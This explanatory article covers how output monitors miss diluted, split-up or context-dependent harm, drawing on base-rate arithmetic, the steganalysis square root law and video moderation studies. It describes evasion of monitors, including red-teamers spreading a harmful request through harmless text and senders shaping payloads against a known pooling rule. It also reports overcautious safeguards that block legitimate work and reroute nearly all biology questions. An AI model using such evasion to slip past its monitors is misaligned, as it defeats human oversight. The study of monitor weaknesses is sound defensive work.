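# How output monitors judge content whose harmful part is diluted or split up

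## What does an output monitor judge, and how can harm be spread through it?

An output monitor is a system that checks content and then passes it, blocks it or escalates it for closer review. Chatbot companies run monitors on their models' answers, and social networks run them on users' posts and comments. A monitor usually gives one verdict on a whole text, which is reasonable when the text is harmful throughout. But the dangerous part may also be short, split into scattered pieces, or dependent on something outside the text.

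Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a guide to cleaning an old house. The answer runs to 3,000 words on limescale, floor wax and window frames, but one 60-word paragraph recommends, by accident, mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. A person who judged the guide by its general character would call it helpful, because 98% of it is. The monitor should base its verdict on the dangerous paragraph.

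### Refusals, input filters and output monitors

Other safeguards act earlier. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, so it may decline to answer, and an input filter reads the request before the model answers it. The request for the cleaning guide is innocent, so neither the model nor the filter has reason to stop it, and only a system that reads the answer can catch the mistake.

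Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also distinguish a model's own safety training, which they call brittle, from an external monitor, a separate classifier that reads the traffic and can block it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, lists refusals, real-time monitors and offline detection as separate layers. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the refusals apart from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same cases. The line between input and output monitors is not always clear, because some monitors, called exchange classifiers, judge an answer together with the prompt that produced it.

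### Four choices that define a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function, to which the operator adds a threshold. The view is the material the monitor receives, which may be the latest message alone, the whole conversation, or the internal activations of the model writing the answer. A monitor that reads activations is a small classifier called a probe. The cadence is how often the monitor judges, which may be once per finished answer, once per message, or continually while the model writes, as a streaming monitor does.

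The scoring function turns the view into a number. In most of the tests by Pramod and colleagues, a language model rated suspicion from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged five ratings for models they ran themselves. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) study guardrail models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers safe or unsafe. The natural score for these models is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A difference above zero means a verdict of unsafe.

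The threshold is the score at which the monitor acts. An operator can move it without retraining anything, which makes it the easiest way to adjust how strict a monitor is. Moving it trades one kind of error against another, and two rates describe the trade. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags:

recall = harmful items flagged / all harmful items

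false-positive rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

Some papers report the same quantities under other names. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but can never reduce either.

### Dilution, fragmentation and context-dependent harm

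Dilution lowers the harmful share of a text by adding harmless text. The harmful share is the length of the harmful passage divided by the length of the whole text. The 60 words about cleaning products make up 20% of a 300-word answer, 2% of a 3,000-word guide and 0.2% of a 30,000-word manual, but they are equally dangerous in all three. Chen and colleagues measure dilution by the same ratio, and they found that guardrail models miss more harmful passages as the surrounding text grows.

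Fragmentation is the division of harmful content into pieces that each look acceptable. For example, a long travel diary might mention a private person's street in one chapter, the colour of her front door in another, and, much later, the hour she leaves for her morning run. No single sentence would trouble a moderator, but a stalker who put them together would know where and when to wait. The pieces can also be spread across successive messages or separate conversations. Pramod and colleagues formally define the version for requests as a sequence of sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together achieve a harmful goal *h*, although none does so alone.

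Context-dependent harm appears only when the content is read with its prompt, an image or earlier messages. "Yes, you can safely double it" is good advice about the vanilla in a cake but may be lethal advice about a heart medicine. Because the words are identical, a monitor that receives only the answer cannot tell the two cases apart, however good its scoring function is.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If a monitor splits the cleaning guide into short passages and scores each separately, the harmful part makes up more of the worst passage than it did of the whole guide, so dilution matters less. But splitting the travel diary this way puts the street and the hour in different passages, so the monitor is even less likely to connect them. Scoring longer passages keeps the pieces together but also includes much more harmless text.

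Harmful content can be diluted or split up even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. People ask for long documents, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) along the way. Chen and colleagues point out that any of these tokens may carry a risk. Harm can also be spread across a long chat, for example when the user is in distress and has no thought of defeating a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs of self-harm or violence that are subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. It also describes requests that look harmless unless you know what the same person wrote in an earlier conversation. In the test conversations on these subjects in the GPT-6 Astra system card, typically no single message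 reveals a harmful intent.

Some users deliberately split up or dilute harmful content. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people Anthropic had engaged to attack its safeguards got past an input filter by spreading a harmful request through a larger harmless text. Whether a violation is deliberate matters when interpreting test results. Pramod and colleagues say that a good score on their benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional violations, but does not show whether it will catch someone trying to evade it.

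### Why rare harm limits how sensitive a monitor may be

Lowering a monitor's threshold can catch harm when the evidence is weak or scattered, but it also flags more harmless answers. Harmful answers are rare, so the false-positive rate applies to almost everything the monitor checks.

Take one million answers, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful answers. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. So out of some 1,090 flags only 90 are right, or about 8%. This last figure is the monitor's precision, and if π is the proportion of harmful answers in the traffic, the general formula is:

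precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Better recall barely raises precision. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful answers at the same false-positive rate, still only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise precision to 47%. If the operator instead lowered the threshold, so that recall rose to 99% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the monitor would catch nine more harmful answers but raise about 9,000 more false alarms, and roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

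Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and complains that the field still does not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

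One in 10,000 is also a realistic figure. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are rates of worrying messages from users, and harmful answers to them are presumably rarer still. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee harmful behaviour, works instead with a rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of all user queries that are malicious, and concedes that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. The two sources count different things, and the choice between them decides almost everything about how good the same monitor looks:

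| Harmful share of one million answers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 8% | 72,000 | 920 | 99% |

*Recall 90%, false-positive rate 0.1%; false flags rounded.*

Detectors in published tests often do much worse than this imaginary one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One has an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random harmless run about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks occurred in 0.1% of runs, the calculated share of its alerts that would be true is 0.4%.

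The same work shows that a detector's false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases it is tested on. With attacks still at 2%, precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A monitor for chemistry questions may therefore perform very well on small talk but poorly on chemistry students' homework.

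Acceptable false-alarm rates also differ greatly between benchmarks and live services. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors because recall at a fixed rate does not depend on how many harmful cases the benchmark contains. But on the million answers above, 10% would mean about 100,000 false flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic for refusal in a month-long trial.

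How low a monitor's threshold can be set depends on what happens after a flag. An earlier stage could use a more sensitive monitor because a flag there did not mean a refusal. A probe that needed little compute screened everything and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needed more. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. A false alarm by the probe uses some extra compute, and the user may never notice it.

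A flag that interrupts the user can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they create friction for legitimate users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns that extra checks on the later model can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems.

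Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, initially rerouting almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted many false positives because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier so that its scores separated benign from dangerous questions more finely. These changes cut rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false positives, but at the risk of letting more dangerous questions through.

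Dilution instead makes the scores of harmful and harmless texts harder to separate. If the paragraph on cleaning products scores 9 out of 10 by itself and 4 inside the long guide, a threshold of 4 would catch it in the guide but would also flag every harmless answer that scores 4 or more.

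## How thinly can a signal be spread before no detector finds it?

Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, has an unusually exact theory of how a signal becomes harder to detect as it is spread more thinly. In the standard example, a sender hides a message in a photograph by changing the brightness of some pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Hiding the message is called steganography, the original photograph is the cover, and the hidden message is the payload. The literature calls the person checking for hidden messages the Warden. She only needs to tell whether a message is present, not read it.

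Checking a 3,000-word guide for one dangerous paragraph is similar to detecting a thinly spread signal, because in both cases the monitor has to find a small suspicious part in a large amount of harmless material.

### From one picture to thousands

Most early steganalysis treated each picture in isolation. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2006) considers large collections. He imagines a criminal who owns many innocent pictures, cuts a secret into small pieces and spreads them across a selection of the pictures. The police seize his computer and run a detector on every picture. Because the detector makes mistakes, it will flag some pictures even if he has hidden nothing.

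Ker tested a weak method of hiding data in pictures against a detector that does fairly well against it. Even when the pictures held as much hidden data as they could, a threshold that caught half of them also flagged about 2 in 10,000 innocent ones. On a disk with 4,000 innocent pictures, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 55%. Pictures that hold only a little hidden data are even harder to tell from innocent ones.

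The Warden therefore has to judge the collection as a whole. Ker calls the sender's task batch steganography and the Warden's task pooled steganalysis. The Warden scores each picture with an ordinary detector, then combines the scores into one verdict using a pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum.

In Ker's model, the sender uses a share *r* of the pictures and fills each of those to a share *p* of its capacity. The length of the message fixes the product, *B* = *r* × *p*. If *B* is 1%, the sender can fill one picture in a hundred completely, fill every picture to 1%, or do something in between. The Warden's detector estimates *p* for each picture, with some random error. Ker assumes that hidden data raises the estimate by *p* and leaves the spread of the errors unchanged. That assumption was approximately true of one of the two detectors he examined and less true of the other.

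### The square root law

Suppose the Warden takes *n* measurements, which may be of pixels or of whole pictures. Without a payload, each measurement averages zero and has independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ. A payload raises *m* of the measurements by δ each, so it raises their sum by *m*δ. The noise in the sum grows more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel. Their variances add up to *n*σ², which gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The Warden's chances depend on the ratio of the two:

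detectability = *m*δ / (σ√*n*), which is proportional to *m* / √*n*

Suppose the payload raises each measurement it alters by δ = 1, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of σ = 1. If the payload alters 100 of 10,000 measurements, the sum rises by 100 and its noise is also 100, so the ratio is 1. With 40,000 measurements the noise is 200, so the sender can alter 200 of them at the same risk. Quadrupling the space only doubles the payload, and the safe rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. In general, the payload that a sender can safely hide grows as the square root of the space available, which is known as the square root law.

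Under the law, if the sender keeps altering 1% of the measurements as the cover grows, the Warden will eventually catch him, because the signal grows faster than the noise. But if he always alters 100 measurements, he becomes safer as the cover grows. Dilution is an example of the second case, because the paragraph on cleaning products stays at 60 words however long the guide becomes.

| Measurements | Recall if 1% are altered | Recall if the number altered grows as √*n* | Recall if 100 are altered |
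|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 40,000 | 64% | 26% | 13% |
| 160,000 | 99% | 26% | 8% |

*Calculated for a Warden who adds up all measurements and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%.*

In the last column recall is sinking towards 5%, which is what the Warden would get by flagging collections at random.

The argument so far shows only that adding up the measurements fails. The proofs of the law show that a cleverer Warden can't do better. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple version in which the cover is a row of *n* independent random bits. An untouched bit is 1 with probability *a*. The payload touches each bit with probability *m*/*n*, and a touched bit is 1 with a different probability, *b*. The Warden can count the ones, and if *m* grows faster than √*n*, her rates of false alarms and misses both shrink towards zero.

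For the other half of the proof, Ker uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It limits how well any test whatever can tell them apart. The payload changes the probability of a 1 by (*m*/*n*) × (*b* − *a*). For small changes the divergence grows as the square of the change, so each bit contributes an amount proportional to (*m*/*n*)², and all *n* bits together contribute:

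*n* × (*m*/*n*)² = *m*²/*n*

If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, this total shrinks to nothing, and even the best possible detector ends up close to guessing.

Later work relaxed the assumption that an image's bits are independent, which doesn't hold for real pictures. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, proved a version of the law for covers in which each pixel's value depends on the one before it. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), by El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, used a richer statistical model of images and sound, and its limit against an optimal detector also agrees with the law. In experiments for *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues varied payload and cover sizes under four detection methods and got results that closely matched the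 law.

For collections of pictures, the square-root law held under each of the three pooling rules that Ker analysed in 2006, with one exception. If the single-picture detector sometimes makes enormous errors, so that the variance of its scores is infinite, evidence from the mean score accumulates more slowly. Ker's detector had this fault. Given the distribution of its errors, his formula implies that a sender with four times as many pictures could hide about 2.4 times as much, compared with twice as much under the law. He advises the Warden to keep extreme errors as rare as possible.

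### Adding up the scores or taking the highest

Suppose 10,000 harmless scores follow the standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 100. Raising one score by 6 moves the sum by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. But the highest of 10,000 harmless scores is typically about 3.8 and exceeds 4.4 in only one batch in twenty, so a score near 6 stands out.

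Now suppose 1,000 of the scores rise by 0.3 each. The highest score hardly changes, because 0.3 is small compared with the ordinary variation between scores. But the sum rises by 300, which is three times its standard deviation.

There are also signals that suit neither rule particularly well. If 100 scores rise by 2, the Warden does better to count how many scores exceed 2:

| What changes | Recall using the sum | Recall using the highest score | Recall using the number of scores above 2 |
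|---|---|---|---|
| 1 score rises by 6 | 6% | 95% | 6% |
| 100 scores rise by 2 | 64% | 57% | 93% |
| 1,000 scores rise by 0.3 | 91% | 6% | 43% |

*Calculated for 10,000 independent scores, with each rule set to flag 5% of harmless batches.*

Each rule performs best in one row, so the best way to pool depends on how the signal was spread. The Warden seldom knows this, and a sender who knows her rule can spread the signal in a way that the rule detects poorly.

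Ker worked out how such a sender would spread a payload against each of three detection rules. One rule counts the pictures with a positive score and ignores how high each score is. A completely full picture then counts for no more than a barely altered one, so the sender's safest choice is to put everything into as few pictures as possible. Another rule takes the mean of the scores, so only the total payload matters and all ways of spreading it are equally risky. The third is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the scores fit some mixture of altered and innocent pictures than an entirely innocent collection. Against this rule, the sender does best by concentrating a large payload in as few pictures as possible but spreading a very small one evenly across all of them. In Ker's calculations, the switch came when the payload was a few tenths of a percent of total capacity.

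Ker then tested the rules on 14,000 greyscale photographs, in collections of up to 4,000. The mean was generally the best rule, although the likelihood ratio test looked likely to overtake it in larger collections. With 0.1% of total capacity in use, detection improved abruptly, from poor for 1,000 pictures to much more reliable for 4,000. The predicted advantage of spreading a tiny payload evenly was only beginning to appear at the smallest payload he could test.

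In practice, many systems use neither a sum nor a likelihood ratio. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) describe a detector that examines the images attached to a series of emails one at a time and flags the whole series if any image triggers it. This is a form of the maximum rule. They argue that how much a sender can safely hide depends as much on the detector as on the channel.

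Their toy example shows how much the detector's rule matters. A detector that reads four bits and flags the string if more than half are ones lets through 11 of the 16 possible strings, including all six that contain two ones. A detector that flags any string containing a 1 lets through only the string of four zeros. This stricter rule catches a signal however thinly it is spread, but it also flags a whole innocent series if even one item is wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent items, this rule will flag 63% of innocent series of 1,000 items.

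### When the Warden does not know how the payload was spread

A Warden who cannot know the sender's strategy might still learn what the common strategies look like. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested this with 10,000 greyscale photographs. They used half to train a single-image detector and split the rest equally between training and testing the pooling rules. They grouped the images into bags of 2 to 200. In each bag that carried a message, they hid an average of 0.1 bits per coefficient (one of the numbers a JPEG file uses to store an image).

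The simulated sender had six strategies. One filled as few images as possible, and two divided the message equally, either among all the images or among half of them. The other three put more data into images whose content made changes harder to detect.

The researchers turned each bag's image scores into a smoothed histogram with 100 points. A simple classifier learned how much weight to give each part of the histogram. This is more flexible than a mean or a maximum, because the classifier can respond to a few very high scores in one bag and to a slight general rise in another. The researchers trained one version on all six strategies, with no information about which one the test would use, and another on the strategy used in the test.

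The version that did not know the strategy beat both the mean and the maximum by about 2 percentage points of error on average, and came within about 0.8 points of the informed version. This gain over two very simple rules is small, but it is most of what the informed version gained over them.

The strategies differed far more in how easily they were detected. Once a bag held 10 images, the Warden made almost no errors against the two strategies that concentrated the message, while the best adaptive strategy remained partly hidden until bags held 100. This is consistent with Ker's finding that concentration is often safest, because he found that for particular pooling rules and warned that a rule that counts very high scores would catch it. A learned histogram can count such scores. The square root law also predicts the improvement with larger bags, since the researchers kept the payload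 per image constant.

The Warden in this experiment had still trained on all six strategies she would face, with bags of the right size and the right average payload. Zakaria and colleagues left unfamiliar strategies to future work. The uninformed version also detected two of the adaptive strategies better than the informed version did, which suggests that the informed version's performance is not a true upper limit.

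### What image size does to a trained detector

The square root law predicts how much the payload should shrink, relative to the image, to keep the risk of detection constant as the image grows. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) tested this prediction with neural networks in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*. For a fair comparison, they cropped smaller images from larger ones, choosing each crop so that hiding data in it was about as difficult as in the original.

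They began with 0.4 bits per pixel in images of 256 × 256 pixels. For images of 512 × 512 pixels, which have four times as many pixels, a version of the law with a logarithmic correction predicted that 0.225 bits per pixel would be equally hard to detect. Networks trained separately on each size reached 69% accuracy on the small images and 62% on the larger ones, so the signal in the larger images was harder to detect than the law had predicted.

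The researchers then searched for the payload at each image size that a second network would detect with the same accuracy, about 76% to 77%. They found payloads of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.29 bits per pixel for images 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide. The total number of bits grew about 3.2 times with the first fourfold increase in area and 3.6 times with the second, well above the factor of about two expected from the law.

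Planolles and colleagues conclude that their images did not satisfy the law's assumptions. The networks may also have used the extra pixels less effectively than an ideal detector would. The law limits what a sender can hide from the best possible Warden, and he can hide more from a weaker one.

A further test is closer to the everyday problem of monitoring texts longer than those in the training data. A network trained on images of the middle size was right about 76% of the time on both smaller and larger ones, but it made different kinds of errors. On the smaller images, it flagged 29% of those without a message and missed 19% of those with one. On the larger images, it flagged only 16% of those without a message but missed 31% of those with one. Adjusting the thresholds of two similar networks for unfamiliar sizes did not improve accuracy. Training on several sizes made accuracy more even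 across sizes, though not equal.

### Where the law stops holding

The law applies to a sender who imitates innocent covers imperfectly. If he could imitate them perfectly, the Warden would have nothing to find, and the safe payload would grow in proportion to the size of the cover. Ker mentions two ways to do this: the sender could know the exact statistics of the covers and match them, or he could keep drawing new covers until one happened to carry his message, which takes a lot of work for a very small payload. Filler, Ker and Fridrich think perfect imitation is unlikely for photographs, because nobody fully knows the statistics of a complex source. Their argument is weaker for text from a language model, since whoever runs the model can see the probability it gives to every possible next token.

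A sender can hide more when the watcher is unsure how noisy her line is. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a sender who is either silent or transmitting over a line that randomly flips some bits, where the watcher's line is noisier than the receiver's. If everyone knows exactly how noisy the lines are, the number of message bits the sender can hide in *n* transmitted bits is proportional to √*n*. If they know only a range for the noise, it can be proportional to *n*. Suppose the watcher knows only that her line flips between 10% and 12% of bits, and she sees 11% flipped. The line could have 11% noise and no message, or 10.5% noise and a hidden message. Watching for longer would let her measure the 11% more precisely, but she still couldn't distinguish between the two.

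Ker met the same difficulty in his experiments. On his main set of photographs, the detector's estimates were too high by only 0.00018 on average, but on some other kinds of picture the bias was 0.005 or more. A bias this large is unimportant when judging one picture, but in a large collection it looks the same as a small payload in every picture. As a result, the pooled tests produced many false alarms.

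A small bias becomes detectable when many scores are added, because the bias accumulates while much of the noise cancels. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.02 is too small to detect in a single standard normal score. Over 10,000 scores, it raises the sum by 200, or two standard deviations, and a rule set to flag 5% of harmless batches flags 64% of biased ones. Over 40,000 scores, the rule flags 99%.

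The Warden can remove the bias by retraining the detector on the right kind of picture, if she knows what kind that is. Otherwise she can allow for the largest bias she thinks plausible, which means missing small payloads, or estimate the bias from the collection itself. Estimating it this way still lets her detect a payload concentrated in a few pictures, because their scores form a separate cluster, but not one spread evenly over the whole collection.

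Some cover images also hide data better than others. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) let a simulated sender use a detector to choose where to put the data. When the sender and the Warden used the same detector, the safe payload for bags of 16 to 4,096 images grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.8, so four times as many images allow about three times the payload. Larger bags can hold more because they contain more images that hardly change a detector's score even when full.

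The researchers also give a formula for a sender who fills the least revealing images first. Suppose the share of images whose squared change in score is below *x* grows as *x* to the power β when *x* is small. The safe payload then grows as *n* to the power 1/(1 + β). If β is 1, this is the square root law. For the four detectors they tested, β was between 0.33 and 0.47, because images whose scores barely change were more common than a β of 1 implies. The formula then gives exponents of 0.68 to 0.75, slightly lower than those in the experiments.

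This advantage shrinks when the Warden uses a different detector from the sender's, even a worse one, because images that look safe to the sender are not always safe from the Warden. In the most extreme case, when the sender relied too heavily on a poor detector, the safe payload grew only as *n* to the power 0.13, far slower than the square root of *n*. This gives defenders a reason to use a detector that others cannot copy or consult.

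### From hidden pixels to harmful text

Much of this also applies to output monitors. Dilution weakens any monitor that effectively averages over the whole text, and a monitor trained only on short answers may make different errors on long ones. Small biases can also add up. If a monitor scores every sentence about household chemicals slightly too high, a long, safe cleaning guide may look like one that is mildly harmful throughout.

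A harmful passage has to be usable by the person who reads it. A steganographer can scatter single bits over thousands of pictures because the receiver has a secret key for finding them. Ker notes that the square root law holds only if this key grows at least in proportion to the payload. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no key. If the letters of a dangerous instruction were scattered through a novel, neither the monitor nor the reader would find them. Harm that a reader can act on therefore tends to come in sentences or paragraphs, which makes it more like one score raised by 6 than 1,000 scores raised by 0.3. That favours pooling rules close to the maximum, provided the monitor's errors on single passages are rare enough. The monitor also has an advantage over the Warden because it can read the harmful words directly.

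The calculation for the sum is less reliable for text, because a classifier that judges meaning does not make independent errors. If it misclassifies the subject of a document, its scores for every passage may be wrong in the same direction. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two of the 10,000 scores would raise the standard deviation of the sum from 100 to about 1,005. The 1,000 scores raised by 0.3 would still add 300, but that would be 0.3 standard deviations instead of 3, and recall would fall from 91% to about 9%. Collecting more passages from the same document would barely improve recall.

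Harmless documents also vary far more than the covers in these models. A chemistry lesson, a crime novel and a cake recipe have different normal scores, and a monitor seldom has the exact score that a harmless version of a given document would have received. This makes it closer to the watcher who knows only a range for the noise. A text with mild harm spread evenly through it could then score within the normal range, however long it is.

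The square root law does not cover the travel diary that reveals a woman's routine, because the law assumes that every altered measurement shifts at least slightly. If a sentence about her street scores the same as a sentence about any other street, the shift δ is zero, and no rule for pooling the separate scores can detect that the diary reveals her routine.

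## How does content moderation fare when only part of a post, thread or video breaks the rules?

Social networks had to deal with partly harmful content long before chatbots did. If ten seconds of a ten-minute video are hateful, a moderator can judge the video as a whole, or find those ten seconds and act only on them. *HateClipSeg* (Wang, Wang and Lee, 2025) argues that judging only whole videos makes platforms more likely to remove an entire video over a brief offence, or to miss the offence. Finding the exact part also shows the uploader what to cut or dispute. *SafeLens* (Wang, Raharja and colleagues) describes a system meant for such appeals, which gives each segment a label, a confidence score and the reasons for any flag.

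Most training data doesn't show where the harm is. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) notes that most studies of hate speech label only the sentence as a whole, and most video datasets have one label per video. A classifier therefore learns either from short sentences with almost no harmless text around them, or from long items in which the harmful part isn't marked.

One reason is that marking the harmful parts takes time. *HateMM* (Das, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators needed about twice a video's running time to label it and mark its hateful parts. People also agree less about parts of a video than about the whole. Wang, Wang and Lee measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Even after annotators had discussed their disagreements in pairs, alpha was 0.82 for whole videos and 0.76 for segments.

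### Finding the toxic words in a post

In 2021 SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, asked teams to find the words that make a post toxic. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset of 10,629 English comments, which averaged about 200 characters and which most readers had already judged toxic. Up to seven raters highlighted the responsible words in each comment, and a character counted as toxic if a majority had marked it.

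The organisers scored each answer by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a post that called someone "an idiot", the raters marked only the five characters of "idiot". A system that marked all eight characters of "an idiot", including the space, would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5/8, for an F1 of 77%. On posts where the raters' majority had marked nothing, a system scored 100% if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything.

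The best of 91 teams reached an average F1 of 70.83% at marking the toxic spans in a text. A list of words that often appeared in the toxic parts of the training data scored 64.98%, and marking characters at random scored 12.22%. The word list did well because most toxic spans were single words such as "stupid". Longer spans were rarer, depended more on context and were harder to find.

Some teams used classifiers trained only on whole-post labels, then estimated how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision. The best of these scored 59.87%, so a classifier can learn a good deal about which parts of a post are toxic without anyone marking them.

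The raters agreed only moderately. Their average Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples. A difference of a point or two between systems may therefore mean little.

Systems did very badly on posts in which no words officially counted as toxic. One such post calls somebody a "despicable piece of trash". Perhaps none of its words counted because the raters highlighted different parts and no part won a majority. Other posts are toxic in subtle ways, without any obviously toxic words. Labelling the whole post suits these better than searching for a toxic phrase.

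The competition left out harmless posts, so it could not show how often a system would find toxic words in them.

### Finding the hateful part of a video

For HateMM, Das and colleagues collected 1,083 videos from BitChute, a lightly moderated video site, and annotators judged 431 of them hateful. Two annotators watched each video, and their agreement on the whole-video label was 0.625 (kappa). On average, the hateful videos lasted 2.56 minutes, and the annotators marked 1.71 of those minutes as hateful. Annotators also marked the hateful segments in *ImpliHateVid* (2025) and in *DeHate*, a collection of 6,689 videos.

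Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification*, used such markings to test how the harmless remainder of a video affects a classifier. They extracted the hateful segments from videos in HateMM and in the English part of MultiHateClip, a dataset that includes YouTube videos. They then trained and tested classifiers on either the whole hateful videos or the segments alone, keeping the non-hateful videos whole in both cases.

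| Hateful examples in training | Hateful examples in testing | Recall on HateMM | Recall on MultiHateClip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole videos | Whole videos | 79% | 51% |
| Whole videos | Segments | 81% | 32% |
| Segments | Whole videos | 39% | 23% |
| Segments | Segments | 99% | 95% |

The third row looks like a severe effect of dilution, but the training data may also explain it. Classifiers that recognised nearly every hateful segment missed most of the videos that contained such segments, even though about two thirds of the footage in HateMM's hateful videos is hateful. When the classifiers were trained on segments, however, every hateful example was a clip and every harmless example was a complete video, so they may have partly learned to tell clips from complete videos. That would raise recall in the last row and lower it in the third.

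Including harmless clips in the training data would have prevented this but also made the task harder. When Yang and colleagues compared transcripts, the harmless parts of hateful videos overlapped with the hateful parts and did not group with ordinary harmless videos.

Wang, Wang and Lee divided 435 videos of 3 to 10 minutes into 11,714 segments, which averaged just under 9 seconds and of which 45% were offensive. They trained a language model to classify single segments from one frame and the transcript. It reached a macro-F1 of 69%, which is the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. The same kind of model had scored 78% and 81% on two earlier datasets that labelled whole videos. Wang and colleagues think that short clips often lack the context needed to recognise subtle hate, though their data was also larger and more complex.

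A second model had to find where each offence began and ended. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the true segment. For example, if an offence runs from 0:20 to 0:40 and the model marks 0:25 to 0:45, they share 15 of the 25 seconds they cover together, a 60% overlap. When the researchers required a 30% overlap, the model found 84% of the offensive segments, but only 45% of its answers were correct. When they required 70%, these figures fell to 42% and 23%. A moderator using this model would often reach roughly the right moment, but would also check many wrong ones.

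Two newer methods try to locate hate in videos without expensive segment labels. *MultiHateLoc* (2025) learns from whole-video labels, and *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models score individual frames or short segments without special training.

Neither HateMM nor HateClipSeg involves heavy dilution. Both teams used lists of slurs to search for videos, and Wang and colleagues also discarded any video that a classifier did not predict to be hateful. The results therefore provide little evidence of how moderation would handle one hateful minute in a two-hour livestream.

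A moderation system may never process the harmful part of a long video. The detector in *CLARA* (2026) keeps only the first 100 clips of a video to limit memory use and computation, which cuts off the end of 8.73% of HateMM videos. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models that process only a few frames can miss brief harmful scenes, and that the risk grows with video length.

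### Moderating every upload

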